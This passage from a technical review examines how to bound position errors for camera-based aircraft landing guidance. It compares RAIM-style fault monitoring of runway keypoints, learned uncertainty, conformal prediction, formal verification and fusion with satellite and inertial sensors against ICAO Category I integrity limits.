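2. **Assign the priors.** Each keypoint is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁴, independently of the others. The four single faults total 4×10⁻⁴.
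3. **Divide the integrity budget.** The algorithm first subtracts the probability of the unlisted faults, here 6×10⁻⁸. Half of the remainder goes to noise and half to faults.
4. **Find the largest fault that might escape.** The monitor may miss a listed fault with a probability of 5×10⁻⁶ / 4×10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 80. A fault that adds 7 standard deviations to the residual escapes about that often.
5. **Convert it to a position error.** For each corner, the algorithm finds the direction of displacement that moves the position furthest for a given residual. This gives the slope, and the steepest slope times 7 is the fault term.
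6. **Add the noise.** The noise term is 4.57 standard deviations of the estimated coordinate.

At 2 km, the resulting along-track level exceeds 700 m. A first-order calculation with the same camera and runway shows why. When the attitude is free, the solver infers the distance almost entirely from the width of the near end of the runway, which is 184 pixels. If the network places one near corner 62 pixels too far out, which is 17 m on the ground, the best fit puts the aircraft about 660 m too close. This pose disagrees with the network's keypoints only at the far end, where it puts each corner 5 pixels farther out than the network did. The two disagreements together give a residual of about 7 standard deviations, which the test misses once in 80 times. Noise adds only about 70 m to the along-track level.

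Nine tenths of the bound therefore allows for a fault that is probably absent. Better pixel accuracy would still shrink the bound, because both terms are proportional to the stated noise, but the main weakness is that four corners provide little redundancy for detecting an error in any one of them.

Supplying the attitude cuts the protection levels about tenfold because the solver can no longer fit a vertical shift of the corners by changing the pitch. The corners' vertical positions then also help to determine the distance and detect a misplaced corner.

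### Comparison with the Category I limits

| Four corners at 2 km, one-pixel noise | Protection level, attitude estimated | Protection level, attitude supplied | Category I alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-track | 24 to 52 m | about 2.5 m | 40 m |
| Height | 24 to 52 m | about 6 m | 35 to 10 m |
| Along-track | over 700 m | below 140 m | none, if "horizontal" means lateral |

Bruvik and colleagues give a single range of protection levels for cross-track position and height when the attitude is estimated. The top of that range, 52 m, exceeds the alert limit for either coordinate, so guidance would be unavailable at 2 km. When the attitude is supplied, the cross-track and height levels are both within even the strictest limits. The along-track level would be far above the 40 m limit if that limit applied in every horizontal direction.

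ICAO's *Proposals for the Amendment of Annex 10, Volume I* (2010) explains that an alert limit restricts the geometry in which a receiver may be used. Satellite geometry depends on where the satellites are in the sky, whereas a camera's geometry depends mainly on the distance to the runway and improves steadily during the approach. A vision system could therefore be unavailable at 5 km but available at 2 km, and the designer can predict the distance at which it becomes available for each runway.

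The simulated levels are not directly comparable with the alert limits, because the study's integrity budget of 10⁻⁵ is fifty times looser than the 2×10⁻⁷ for Category I. However, the levels depend only weakly on the budget. With the attitude supplied and a budget of 2×10⁻⁷, the noise multiplier rises from 4.57 to 5.39, and the largest fault that might escape detection grows in the same proportion. Each level therefore increases by about 18%, to roughly 3 m across the track and 7 m in height, which is still within the 10 m limit that ICAO requires for GBAS.

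The false-alarm probability allowed for each test also needs adjusting. The study uses 10⁻⁵, but the Category I continuity figure of 8×10⁻⁶ covers 15 seconds, or 150 images at ten a second. If the errors in successive images were independent, each image could be allowed only about 5×10⁻⁸. With two degrees of freedom, the alarm threshold would rise from 4.8 to 5.8 standard deviations and the fault term would grow by about 14%, which is also tolerable.

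Adding keypoints helps most at first. With the full pose estimated, going from four keypoints to twenty cuts the along-track level at 1 km more than tenfold, to about 32 m, but ten more lower it only to just under 26 m. Most of the early gain comes from having more than the two spare measurements that four corners provide. After that, the noise term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of keypoints. The fault term shrinks somewhat faster because each keypoint has less influence on the position, although the growing noise in the residual makes a single fault harder to detect.

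### When the budget is too small for any finite level

Changing the budget has a much larger effect if it forces the monitor to cover more faults. With four corners and a prior of 10⁻⁴ each, there are six possible pairs, and the probability that some pair is faulty is about

6 × (10⁻⁴)² = 6×10⁻⁸.

If two runway corners are wrong, the other two supply only four measurements for the six unknowns of a full pose. The monitor cannot protect against such a fault, so the fault's full probability must be subtracted from the integrity budget. In Category I this uses 30% of the 2×10⁻⁷ budget, and the algorithm can still compute a protection level from the rest.

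The strictest ILS figure is 0.5×10⁻⁹ per landing, and pairs of faults alone exceed it by a factor of 120. That leaves no allowance for anything else, and since an uncovered fault can be of any size, no finite protection level exists. SLCAA's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024), Sierra Leone's version of the ICAO standards, sets this figure separately for the localizer and the glide path. A camera replaces both transmitters, so it should arguably be allowed the total of 10⁻⁹, but pairs of faults exceed even that by a factor of 60.

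This obstacle arises only with four corners and an unknown attitude, and there are two ways around it. One is to supply the attitude. Two good corners then provide four measurements for three unknowns, so the monitor can cover faults in pairs of corners. Only triple faults remain uncovered, and their probability of 4×10⁻¹² fits easily within the budget. However, the protection levels become much larger, because the worst pair is the two near corners, and without them the solver has only the far end of the runway. For the example camera at 2 km, a first-order calculation with a budget of 0.5×10⁻⁹ gives about 6 m across the track, over 1,000 m along it and 27 m in height. The height level is finite but far above the 10 m limit, and a Category III landing needs an even tighter limit.

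The other way is to use more keypoints, such as threshold markings or points along the edges. Five are enough to cover faulty pairs when the full pose is unknown. But each new keypoint can also fail. With seven keypoints, the probability of a faulty pair exceeds 2×10⁻⁷, so the monitor has to cover pairs even for Category I. With twenty, the probability is about 1.9×10⁻⁶ for a faulty pair and 1.1×10⁻⁹ for a faulty triple, so a monitor built to the strictest ILS figure has to cover triples as well. Bruvik and colleagues find that covering pairs raises the protection levels, but by a smaller proportion as the number of keypoints grows.

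These results are very sensitive to the assumed prior probability of a keypoint fault, because the probability of two simultaneous faults depends on its square. For four corners and a full pose, a finite protection level exists at Category I only if the prior is below about 1.8×10⁻⁴ per keypoint, which is less than twice the assumed value. For a budget of 0.5×10⁻⁹, the prior would have to be below 9×10⁻⁶. The priors must also apply to a whole approach, as the budgets do. A prior of 10⁻⁴ per image would mean a higher prior per approach unless the same faults persisted throughout.

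### What the calculation assumes

Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that their weakest input, the prior of 10⁻⁴, is an assumption. They say that operational use would require a bound on the real fault rate and a check of the stated uncertainties. The assumption that faults are independent also looks doubtful in the group's own work. When Valentin and colleagues' network misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 m, both corners there moved together. If only one approach in 100,000 had a mistake of that kind, paired faults would be over 150 times as likely as the independence assumption implies, and their probability would be fifty times the whole Category I budget. Extra points along the runway edges would not help much if the network found all of them by following the same wrong line.

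Treating the supplied attitude as exact is another idealisation. A pitch error of 0.05° at 2 km moves the calculated height by about 4 m, which is two thirds of the 6 m protection level before any noise, and the residual test would miss it about 95% of the time. A realistic protection level would include the attitude's uncertainty and lie between the two columns of the table. It could still be much closer to the better column, because estimating attitude from the corners gives protection levels above 4° for yaw and roll, and an inertial system is far more accurate than that.

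The algorithm also treats the camera geometry as linear near the estimated pose. This is reasonable for a protection level of a few metres, but not for one of 700 m at a distance of 2 km. For the misplaced near corner, the linear formula gives a range error of 660 m in either direction. The exact formula for apparent width gives about 500 m if the aircraft seems too close and 1,000 m if it seems too far away, so the linear bound is too small in the second case.

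In their 2026 simulations, Bruvik and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the true corner positions instead of using a neural network's estimates. This tests the algebra and the geometry, but not whether a network's errors behave as assumed. They plan to use real images from LARD next. These images could show how often a network badly misplaces a corner, but they do not include aircraft positions, so they cannot show whether a protection level contains the position error.

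In *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, Gupta and Gao (2021) tested a different method on real images from road vehicles. They trained a network to compare a camera image with a laser-scanned map and estimate how far the car was from its supposed position. They repeated the comparison from 24 nearby starting positions. If the network is reliable, all 24 should imply the same true position, so the scatter among them indicates how far to trust it. They then combined the 24 estimates into one probability distribution and calculated the protection level from its tails, without priors or a list of faults.

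Gupta and Gao set the integrity risk at 1% and tested the method on a drive through Karlsruhe not used for training. The protection levels contained the true error about 99% of the time, typically exceeding it by less than a metre. When they used only the network's own uncertainty estimate, the lateral and longitudinal bounds failed 5% of the time. Setting the risk below 1% either did not reduce failures proportionally or made the protection levels much larger and false alarms much more frequent. Even at 1%, many of the alarms were false.

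A risk of 1% is 50,000 times the Category I figure. The comparison partly favours the RAIM approach, which has a principled way to reach small probabilities without learning the shape of the extreme tail from data. But it reaches them by multiplying an assumed prior by a missed-detection probability from a Gaussian model, and no experiment with real images has yet tested either factor at the values used.

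Even with more data, the monitor could not detect errors shared by all the keypoints. Valentin and colleagues note that their test weakens as the pixel errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can leave no residual at all. Some shared errors are harmless. If all the corners shift sideways by the same amount, a solver that estimates the attitude treats the shift as yaw and still finds the right position. But if the network detects a parallel runway of the same size instead, the corners are perfectly consistent with each other and the position is wrong by the distance between the runways. Supplying the attitude does not help, because the two runways point the same way. Adding keypoints does not help either, because all the markings on the wrong runway are consistent with each other. Satellite receivers have the same limitation, but their measurements come from separate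 satellites with separate clocks, whereas here one network predicts every keypoint from one image.

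## The view that learned uncertainty can serve as the error bound

A RAIM-style monitor checks only whether runway corners agree with one another, and makes little use of what the image shows about their quality. A corner in haze looks different from a sharp one, and a network trained on many images with known errors can learn how large its error tends to be in each case. On this view, the network should output a distribution for its own error, and the protection level is the distance that the error exceeds with the permitted probability under that distribution.

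Deriving the bound from recorded errors would remove the weakest inputs to the RAIM calculation. This method needs no list of faults, assumed fault probability or spare measurements, so it would still work with only three corners in view. It also doesn't require keypoints to fail independently. If the network sometimes misplaces both far corners together, the recorded errors include those cases, and the bound allows for them. A designer can also record errors in the final position, which include the effects of the solver and the camera calibration.

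### Training a network to predict its error

Datasets label the true position of each corner but not the uncertainty. Engineers therefore choose a training loss that is lowest when the predicted uncertainty matches the errors. The usual choice is the **negative log-likelihood**. For one coordinate with error r and predicted standard deviation σ, it is

L = r²/(2σ²) + ln σ

plus a constant. The first term penalises overconfidence and the second penalises excessive caution. For an error of 1 pixel, the loss is 1.31 if σ is 0.5, 0.50 if σ is 1, and 0.82 if σ is 2. The network can't know its error on a particular image, so in effect it learns one σ for all images that look alike to it. The loss is lowest when σ² equals their mean squared error. For a keypoint with two coordinates, a 2×2 covariance matrix Σ takes the place of σ²:

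L = ½ rᵀΣ⁻¹r + ½ ln|Σ|

The averaging can hide rare failures. Suppose the typical error is 1 pixel, but one image in 10,000 has an error of 100 pixels and looks no different from the rest. The best σ for the whole group is 1.4 pixels, so the large error is 71 standard deviations out.

Valentin and colleagues trained their network to predict locations and uncertainties together. Klushyn and colleagues start from an already trained YOLO-Pose model, a fast detector that finds objects and their keypoints in one pass. They freeze it and train extra output layers to predict a covariance for each keypoint. The predicted keypoint locations do not change, so earlier tests of their accuracy remain valid. The training gives more weight to confident detections, which the system would use in flight, and to small objects. Without the extra weight on small objects, large ones dominate the training and the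 uncertainties for small ones are less reliable, which on an approach would affect the runway most when it is far away.

A variance learned in this way describes errors on images like those in the training set. Ensembles are meant to cover unfamiliar images too. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and add the variance of their predicted locations to the average variance the networks output. If five networks each output a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, but their predicted locations have a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the combined standard deviation is 3.04 pixels.

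The spread among an ensemble's estimates reveals only the errors that its networks do not share. Zouzou and colleagues found no clear image-to-image correlation between the overlap scores of their two runway detectors, which gives some reason for optimism. But those detectors had different architectures, and the five taxiing networks that Chakraborty and colleagues tested sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Ensembles also multiply the computing time.

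### Measuring and correcting the uncertainty

The basic test of calibration is coverage. If the network draws a 95% region around each predicted corner, about 95% of the true corners should lie inside their regions. Klushyn and colleagues compare nominal and observed coverage at every level from 1% to 99% and average the differences.

A network could pass this test by outputting the same covariance for every image. To detect this, the researchers also sort the keypoints by predicted variance, divide them into groups, and compare the predicted and observed error sizes in each group. Calibrated networks can still differ in **sharpness**, which is how narrow their predicted distributions are. A sharper network gives smaller protection levels, and so better availability.

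Recalibration uses images kept out of training to correct the uncertainties. This is usually necessary because errors on the training images are smaller than errors in service. In **temperature scaling**, engineers multiply all the covariances for a given keypoint by one factor, τ². If all images are weighted equally, the best τ² is half the average of rᵀΣ⁻¹r. An average of 2.88 instead of the expected 2 gives a τ of 1.2, the size of correction that Valentin and colleagues recommended for their network.

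Temperature scaling applies a single factor, so it cannot correct the shape of the error distribution. Klushyn and colleagues tested their method on COCO, a public set of photographs in which the keypoints are people's joints. For the larger of their two YOLO-NAS models, temperature scaling roughly halved the mismatch between predicted and observed error sizes, but the average coverage error rose from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The true errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Fitting a Student-t distribution, which allows for such tails, reduced the coverage error to 0.2 points.

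They attribute the heavy tails partly to training the keypoint locations with object keypoint similarity. This loss multiplies the correction that a squared-error loss would make by exp(−u²/2), where u is the error divided by the tolerance, so an error of three times the tolerance gets only about 1% of the squared-error correction.

### Results on real landings

For landing, Klushyn and colleagues used over a million images from cameras on aircraft approaching several airports by day, at dusk and dawn, and at night. Each sequence runs from about 6 km before the threshold to touchdown, with true positions from differential GPS. They reserved 5% of the images for recalibration and used a Gaussian distribution because the filter that combines the camera with other sensors needs one. Observed coverage was close to nominal, and calibration was similar whether the runway appeared small or large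 in the image.

They also tried discarding the most uncertain keypoints. This removed about one keypoint in six on COCO, many of them knees and ankles that the network had assigned to the wrong leg, and improved coverage further on the landing images. They chose the threshold using a rule that gives equal weight to the fraction of good keypoints lost and the fraction of bad ones kept, whereas an integrity requirement would give far more weight to the bad ones.

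Discarding keypoints also reduces redundancy. If the system discards one of the four corners, it can run a residual test only if another instrument supplies the attitude.

These results are good evidence that a network can predict its ordinary errors, but much weaker evidence of integrity. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the 99% region ends at 3.0 standard deviations, whereas a risk of 2×10⁻⁷ corresponds to 5.6, and extrapolating from one to the other depends entirely on the assumed Gaussian shape. The calibration measures also cover only runways that the network detected approximately correctly. They therefore leave out badly located runways, which, unlike missed ones, have a measurable keypoint error and could mislead an aircraft.

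The clearest warning is an approach in fog at Charlotte, where conditions were unlike the training data. The network failed in several frames, and its predicted covariances did not consistently grow when it did. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that treating the covariances as a complete safety signal risks false confidence, and that a system also needs other safeguards, such as monitoring for unfamiliar images or checking the integrity of the navigation solution.

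### Conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** avoids assuming a distribution by counting past errors. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Train the network on one set of images and keep n others for calibration.
2. Give each calibration image a score that increases with the error, such as the largest corner error in pixels.
3. Choose an acceptable risk α and calculate (n + 1)α, rounded down to a whole number k. The bound is the k-th largest score.
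4. In flight, draw a circle with this radius around each predicted corner.

Suppose nine calibration images have scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 6.0 pixels. For a risk of 20%, k is 2 and the radius is 1.6 pixels. For a risk of 10%, k is 1 and the radius is 6.0 pixels. For a risk of 5%, k is 0 and no finite radius can be guaranteed.

The method requires the new image and the calibration images to be **exchangeable**, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the ten possible ranks, so it exceeds the second-largest calibration score with probability 2 in 10. This holds for any network and any error distribution, though a poor network produces larger circles. The score can also be the error divided by the network's predicted standard deviation. The circles then grow in haze, and the guarantee holds even if those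 predictions are badly calibrated.

In *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang and Pavone (2023) extend these regions from keypoints to poses. They multiply each keypoint's pixel error by the network's peak probability for that keypoint, so a confident mistake gets a high score. The image's score is the largest of these products, so a single threshold covers all the keypoints, no matter how their errors are correlated.

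Yang and Pavone next find every pose that would place all the keypoints inside their regions. This set contains the true pose exactly when the regions contain all the true keypoints, so the two events have the same probability. This avoids the linear approximation that fails at long range. The largest distance between an average pose and any pose in the set serves as a protection level. Finding this maximum exactly is difficult, so Yang and Pavone solve a simplified problem whose answer is never smaller than the true maximum.

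They calibrated the method with 200 images of small objects on a table and tested it on 1,214 images, including those 200. At risks of 10% and 40%, the sets contained the true pose in about 90% and 60% of images, usually to within five percentage points. Whenever a set contained the true pose, the calculated bound exceeded the actual error. Some bounds were too loose to be useful, with rotation limits of 180°. Each calculation took about 8 seconds on a workstation, longer than the Category I time-to-alert. A simpler version took 0.1 seconds but gave looser bounds.

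Zouzou and colleagues used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes from their runway detectors. They set a total risk of 30% and calibrated each side of the box separately at a quarter of that. The enlarged boxes contained the true box in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, above the 70% target. The enlargement was modest, averaging 11% to 16% in linear size, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side.

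Enlarging the boxes raised conformal mAP, a stricter score for boxes that contain the whole runway, from about 1% to 53–57%, and lowered ordinary mAP by one to four points. A box with a generous margin is useful for cropping the image, but it cannot replace a position bound. One version adds 21 pixels to the width of every box, which would double the apparent width of a distant runway 21 pixels across.

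### The sample needed for navigation

The nine-image example has the same limit as a full-scale system. A finite bound at risk α requires (n + 1)α to be at least 1, so the number of calibration cases, n, must be at least about 1/α. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With the minimum number of cases, there is a 37% chance that the true risk for the actual set exceeds α. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about three times as many cases.

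| Risk α | Fewest cases for a finite bound | Cases for 95% confidence that the true risk is below α |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Yang and Pavone) | 9 | 29 |
| 1% (Gupta and Gao) | 99 | 299 |
| 2×10⁻⁷ (Category I) | 5 million | 15 million |
| 0.5×10⁻⁹ (strictest ILS figure) | 2 billion | 6 billion |

Each calibration case must be an approach, because the integrity risk is per approach and because, as Yang and Pavone note, frames from one video are usually not exchangeable. The score for an approach would be its worst error. If the cameras in the Airbus dataset recorded ten images a second, a million images would represent about 1,200 approaches, with about 60 in the 5% reserved for calibration. Sixty approaches can support a finite bound at a risk of 1.6%.

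A larger sample would not necessarily give a useful bound. With 5 million approaches, the Category I bound is the largest score in the sample. If the network chose a parallel runway once in 100,000 approaches, the sample would contain about 50 such errors. If the scores were errors in metres, the bound would be at least the distance between the runways, and the system would be unavailable everywhere. Dividing each error by its predicted uncertainty would help only if that uncertainty was unusually large whenever the network chose the wrong runway.

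The guarantee is also an average over conditions. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in heavy rain and all the failures happen there. An average risk of 2×10⁻⁷ would then mean a risk of 2×10⁻⁵ in heavy rain, a hundred times the limit. Meeting the limit on average is not enough, because the integrity requirement applies to each landing.

The guarantee no longer applies if the runway or weather differs from the calibration set. Bougacha and colleagues restricted the *LARD 2.0* dataset to clear weather, partly because some of their image sources cannot render anything else. The dataset reserves separate airports for testing, which is the right way to measure performance at new airports, but images from one airport share its markings and surroundings. A guarantee for an airport outside the dataset must therefore treat each airport, not each image, as one exchangeable case. The roughly 130 test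 airports support a finite bound only at a risk of about 0.8% or higher, however many images each one supplies.

### Conditional, weighted and partial guarantees

One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group of conditions, such as rain at night with the runway 2 km away. Each group then has its own guarantee but also needs its own sample, so twenty groups at the Category I risk would need 100 million approaches in total. Each guarantee would still average over the remaining variation within its group, such as the state of the runway paint.

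Another approach is to weight the calibration cases. If fog occurs in 1% of approaches in service but only 0.1% of the calibration set, each foggy case receives ten times its normal weight. This corrects the difference in frequency if the designer knows the ratio accurately, but it cannot help with conditions missing from the calibration set. Klushyn and colleagues use similar weights in training and acknowledge that theirs are heuristic. Zouzou and colleagues mention a further variant that uses networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the image changes slightly. This protects against small disturbances but not against a new kind of runway.

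A more practical option is to use conformal prediction only for ordinary errors and leave the large ones to a monitor. A designer could define a fault as any corner outside its conformal region. Bruvik and colleagues assumed a total fault probability of 4×10⁻⁴ for four corners. Conformal prediction could support that figure with data from about 2,500 approaches. If the whole Category I budget were reserved for faults, the monitor could miss up to one fault in 2,000.

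This would replace an assumed fault probability with a measured one, although the measured value would still be an average over conditions. It would not establish how often two corners are wrong together. Bruvik and colleagues' independence assumption implies a probability of 6×10⁻⁸ for this, and confirming that figure in the same way would take about 17 million approaches.

### Bounds from verification and geometry

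Formal verification can prove a bound for every image in a defined set, without a statistical sample. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with a single image and several altered versions of it, such as ones with different brightness, motion blur or dust on the lens. The set contains every possible blend of these images. The method converts the permitted pose error into a limit for each keypoint, then uses a verification program to check whether any blend could push a keypoint beyond its limit. To make this feasible, it replaces some of the network's operations with simpler ones.

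Their example is an overhead view of a parked airliner with 23 keypoints. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) extends this verification by checking all the keypoints jointly. This should be less restrictive, because a pose can often tolerate a large error in one keypoint if the others are accurate. With either method, the result applies only to the neighbourhood of the images checked, so it can support the case for approving a network but does not supply a protection level for a new image in flight.

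In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) calculate a bound for each new image. They use the pinhole model to calculate how the runway's edges would look from any position and pitch angle. They divide the possible states into small regions and calculate in advance which pixels the edges could occupy from each one. For each region, the system keeps only those pixels of a new image and checks whether they form the expected lines. The matching region must contain the true state. An ordinary network also estimates the state, and if its estimate falls outside that region, the system uses the region's centre instead.

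The guaranteed error is at most 4Lδ, where δ is the size of a region and L is the largest change in state for a given change in the projected edges. L increases with distance because a one-pixel change corresponds to a larger change in position farther out, so a real approach would need very small regions at long range. Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested 27 regions with a model runway 0.3 m long and a camera less than 2 m away. Preparing the regions took about nine hours. Dividing each of the four coordinates ten times as finely would produce 10,000 times as many regions.

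The proof also requires simple images from an event camera, which records changes in brightness and here produces black-and-white outlines. It assumes that nothing else in the scene looks like a runway and that no noise affects the pixels close to the runway's edges. The model omits roll and yaw.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) relaxes several of these conditions. Its method bounds all six pose coordinates, allows for uncertainty in the camera and the target's dimensions, and tolerates up to a chosen number of incorrect pixels. It discards every group of poses that could not have produced the image, then uses the positions of the target's corners to narrow down the rest. It still assumes that noise never removes pixels along the target's edges, although snow or fog could easily remove them.

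If the assumptions hold, the true pose must lie within the bound, so the integrity risk is the probability that any of them fails. For Category I, this would have to be below 2×10⁻⁷ per approach. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's assumption that only one runway is in view would often fail, because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.

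## The view that other sensors should carry most of the requirement

A position accurate to within a few tens of metres is enough to distinguish two parallel runways without a camera. Satellite navigation provides such a position on almost every approach, and an inertial system can maintain it for a while if the signals fail. Some navigation engineers would therefore use the camera as only one source among several. Sensors with decades of service behind them would then meet most of the integrity requirement, so nobody would have to prove that a network on its own misleads the crew less than once in five million approaches.

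The main argument for this view is that the sensors fail for different reasons. Radio interference can block every satellite signal at once and fog blinds a camera, but neither affects the other sensor. An inertial system uses no outside signals, so neither affects it, although its errors grow with time. Inertial attitude also tightens the camera's protection levels, and a rough position from any other source can expose errors shared by all the runway corner measurements.

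According to Inside GNSS, authorities are reducing conventional radio aids to a minimum network, so approaches increasingly depend on satellites. The crew has to abandon a satellite-based precision approach if the satellite service fails. A camera that only had to cover such failures would go unused on most flights.

### From an accident target to a figure for the camera

Engineers at Safran, a French avionics manufacturer, and ENAC, France's civil aviation university, have worked out the performance such a camera would need. Thys, Macabiau and colleagues proposed the design in *Integrity And Continuity Concepts of a Vision-Integrated Navigation System* (2025) and published the figures in Inside GNSS in 2026. They start from an acceptable accident risk of 10⁻⁸ per approach and assume about ten incidents for each accident, which gives an acceptable incident risk of 10⁻⁷. They divide this equally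 between integrity and continuity.

| Per approach | Integrity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Incident risk | 5×10⁻⁸ | 5×10⁻⁸ |
| Credit for the crew's ability to recover | × 7 | × 2,000 |
| Requirement for the navigation system | 3.5×10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Share for on-board monitoring of signals and images | 2×10⁻⁷ | 8×10⁻⁵ |

The crew can often manage a loss of guidance in the final seconds by looking outside, so the continuity figure is much looser. An aircraft without a pilot would lose both credits. On-board equipment failures have separate allowances.

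The researchers then divide the entire 2×10⁻⁷ budget for a camera-based position into two parts. They assign 4×10⁻⁸ to unusually large noise without a fault, and the printed figure for vision faults is 1.6×10⁻⁸. These add up to only 5.6×10⁻⁸. The exponent in the fault figure is probably wrong, since 1.6×10⁻⁷ would make the total exact.

The researchers assume that a vision fault occurs on 1.6×10⁻⁴ of approaches and lasts for the whole approach. This rate is slightly more cautious than an earlier suggestion of 10⁻⁴, but no service record supports either. As in RAIM, dividing the fault share by this rate gives the permitted missed-detection probability:

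- with a share of 1.6×10⁻⁷, it is 10⁻³, or one fault in 1,000;
- with the printed 1.6×10⁻⁸, it is 10⁻⁴, or one fault in 10,000.

### One filter or two

The obvious design uses one Kalman filter to blend the satellite, inertial, barometric and camera measurements into a single position. A fault in any of them can corrupt that position, so they have to share one integrity budget. The usual satellite-inertial system allocates half of its 2×10⁻⁷ budget to noise and half to satellite faults. If camera faults took 1.6×10⁻⁷, only 4×10⁻⁸ would remain for noise and satellite faults. Splitting that remainder equally would cut the satellite share from 10⁻⁷ to 2×10⁻⁸, even on approaches where the satellites worked perfectly.

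Protection levels would hardly change, because the Gaussian multiplier for noise would rise only from 5.33 to 5.61. But the SBAS ground network detects the satellite faults, and its provider designed it to a fixed integrity figure. An avionics manufacturer can't make that figure five times stricter to accommodate a camera.

Thys and colleagues run two navigation solutions in parallel. The main one uses the satellites, the inertial unit and the barometric altimeter. The other uses the camera with the same inertial unit and altimeter. The system uses the main solution while the augmented satellite service is available and switches to the camera solution once it declares that service lost. Because only one solution guides the aircraft at any moment, camera faults don't count against the satellite solution's budget, and each solution can have the full 2×10⁻⁷.

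This protects the satellite requirement but does not relax the camera's integrity requirement. The researchers are right not to average the camera's risk over all approaches, because ICAO applies the integrity requirement to each landing, and a jammer near an airport could leave the camera guiding every arrival for hours. With averaging, if satellite guidance failed on one approach in 1,000, the camera could mislead the crew on one in 5,000 of those approaches and still meet 2×10⁻⁷. The network itself may have a fault rate above 2×10⁻⁷ only because a monitor catches most of its faults, and the same would be true on an aircraft with no satellite receiver.

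The switch also responds only to a declared loss of service. If someone transmitted false satellite signals that the receiver accepted as genuine (spoofing), the system would keep using the main solution. That solution contains no camera data, so the camera could reveal the error only if the system also compared the two solutions.

### The gain in continuity

The camera's requirement is much milder for continuity. Without a camera, the satellite signal has to meet the 8×10⁻⁵ on its own. With one, the crew loses guidance only if both sources fail. The researchers assume that weather prevents any camera measurement on one approach in 20, and they allow another 3×10⁻² for false alarms. The camera may therefore be missing on 8% of approaches, and the satellite signal on one in 1,000:

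8×10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 8×10⁻⁵

The satellite allowance is now 12.5 times looser. The on-board vision equipment has its own continuity figure of 10⁻¹ per approach, which allows for dirt and water droplets on the lens.

The size of the gain depends almost entirely on the weather assumption. If weather blinded the camera on one approach in five, the satellite allowance would relax by a factor of only 4.3. The average also doesn't show when the failures occur. At 135 knots, the aircraft descends from about 115 m to 60 m in the last 15 seconds before a Category I decision height. If the cloud base is at 60 m, neither the pilot nor an ordinary camera can see anything during that time. An infrared camera might do better in some conditions, but the researchers accept that no existing optical system can make total blindness negligibly rare. The backup is therefore most reliable in clear weather, when the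 crew could probably land by eye.

The generous false-alarm allowance does help with integrity. The test runs once a second, so an allowance of 3×10⁻² over 150 seconds permits a false-alarm probability of 2×10⁻⁴ per test, twenty times the figure Bruvik and colleagues used. In their four-corner test with unknown attitude, this lowers the alarm threshold from 4.8 to 4.1 standard deviations. The largest fault likely to go undetected is then 7.1 standard deviations if the monitor may miss one fault in 1,000, and 7.8 if it may miss one in 10,000. The apparent misprint therefore changes the permitted miss rate tenfold but the fault term in the protection level by only about 9%.

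### Using the camera to check other guidance

A camera could also monitor another landing aid without guiding the aircraft. Hecker's *Optical Aircraft Positioning for Monitoring of the Integrated Navigation System* traces optical positioning for landing back to the 1960s and focuses on using it for integrity monitoring during the final approach. In this role, a network error can only raise a false alarm or leave an error in the other system undetected, so it can't mislead the crew by itself.

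Suppose a camera checks a Level 2 localizer, which is allowed to give false guidance on one landing in ten million. If weather makes the camera unusable on one approach in 20, and it misses one localizer fault in 100 on the rest, about 6% of the faults go unnoticed. The camera reduces the risk of undetected false guidance from 10⁻⁷ to 6×10⁻⁹, even though it performs far below any integrity standard.

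If other sensors carry most of the integrity requirement, the network's errors become mainly a continuity problem. If the network misplaced the runway on 1.6×10⁻⁴ of approaches, and each mistake made the crew abandon a sound ILS signal, these false alarms would be four times the localizer's allowance for signal loss over 150 seconds. Requiring the network and ILS to disagree for a few seconds before raising an alarm would remove alarms caused by single bad images, but a persistent mistake would still end the approach. The camera's warning could be advisory only, but the system could then claim less integrity credit.

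VISION, a European-Japanese project, combined monitoring with backup guidance. *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach* describes its filter as a way to continue the approach if ILS or satellite guidance degrades or fails. According to CORDIS's *Validation of Integrated Safety-enhanced Intelligent flight cONtrol*, the project's official summary, partners flew single-camera and stereo systems on a drone to test image capture and processing. They evaluated the navigation filters, including fault detection and protection levels, in simulations with emulated sensors and on recorded data with modelled sensor faults added. The summary calls this evaluation a feasibility study and gives no measured integrity risk.

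### Landmarks as extra satellites

Vision-aided RAIM, the method of Fu and colleagues, is a fused design. It first converts the camera's angles into distances. For landmarks i and j, the cosine rule gives

mᵢ² + mⱼ² − 2mᵢmⱼ cos θᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ²,

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the unknown distances from the aircraft, θᵢⱼ is the angle between the two lines of sight and dᵢⱼ is the surveyed distance between the landmarks. Three landmarks give three equations for three distances, which then enter the RAIM calculation like ranges to satellites.

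The researchers simulated 100,000 approaches to LinZhi, a Chinese airport where mountains sometimes leave only four satellites in view, one too few for RAIM. On one sample approach, adding the camera reduced the horizontal protection level from 41 m to between 12 and 26 m, and the vertical level from 56 m to between 22 and 40 m, depending on image resolution. These levels were low enough for APV-I and, with good images, for a satellite approach with a 35 m vertical alert limit, but not for the 20 m limit of APV-II. The vertical level fell partly because the landmarks are below the aircraft and the satellites are above it. GPS with the camera also detected a 50 m error in one satellite's range 97.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for GPS alone.

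These results show that a fused design gives better guidance than a parallel one while both sources work. But the simulated camera had Gaussian noise, and Fu and colleagues left protection levels for visual faults to later work. Those faults are what tighten the budget in a single filter.

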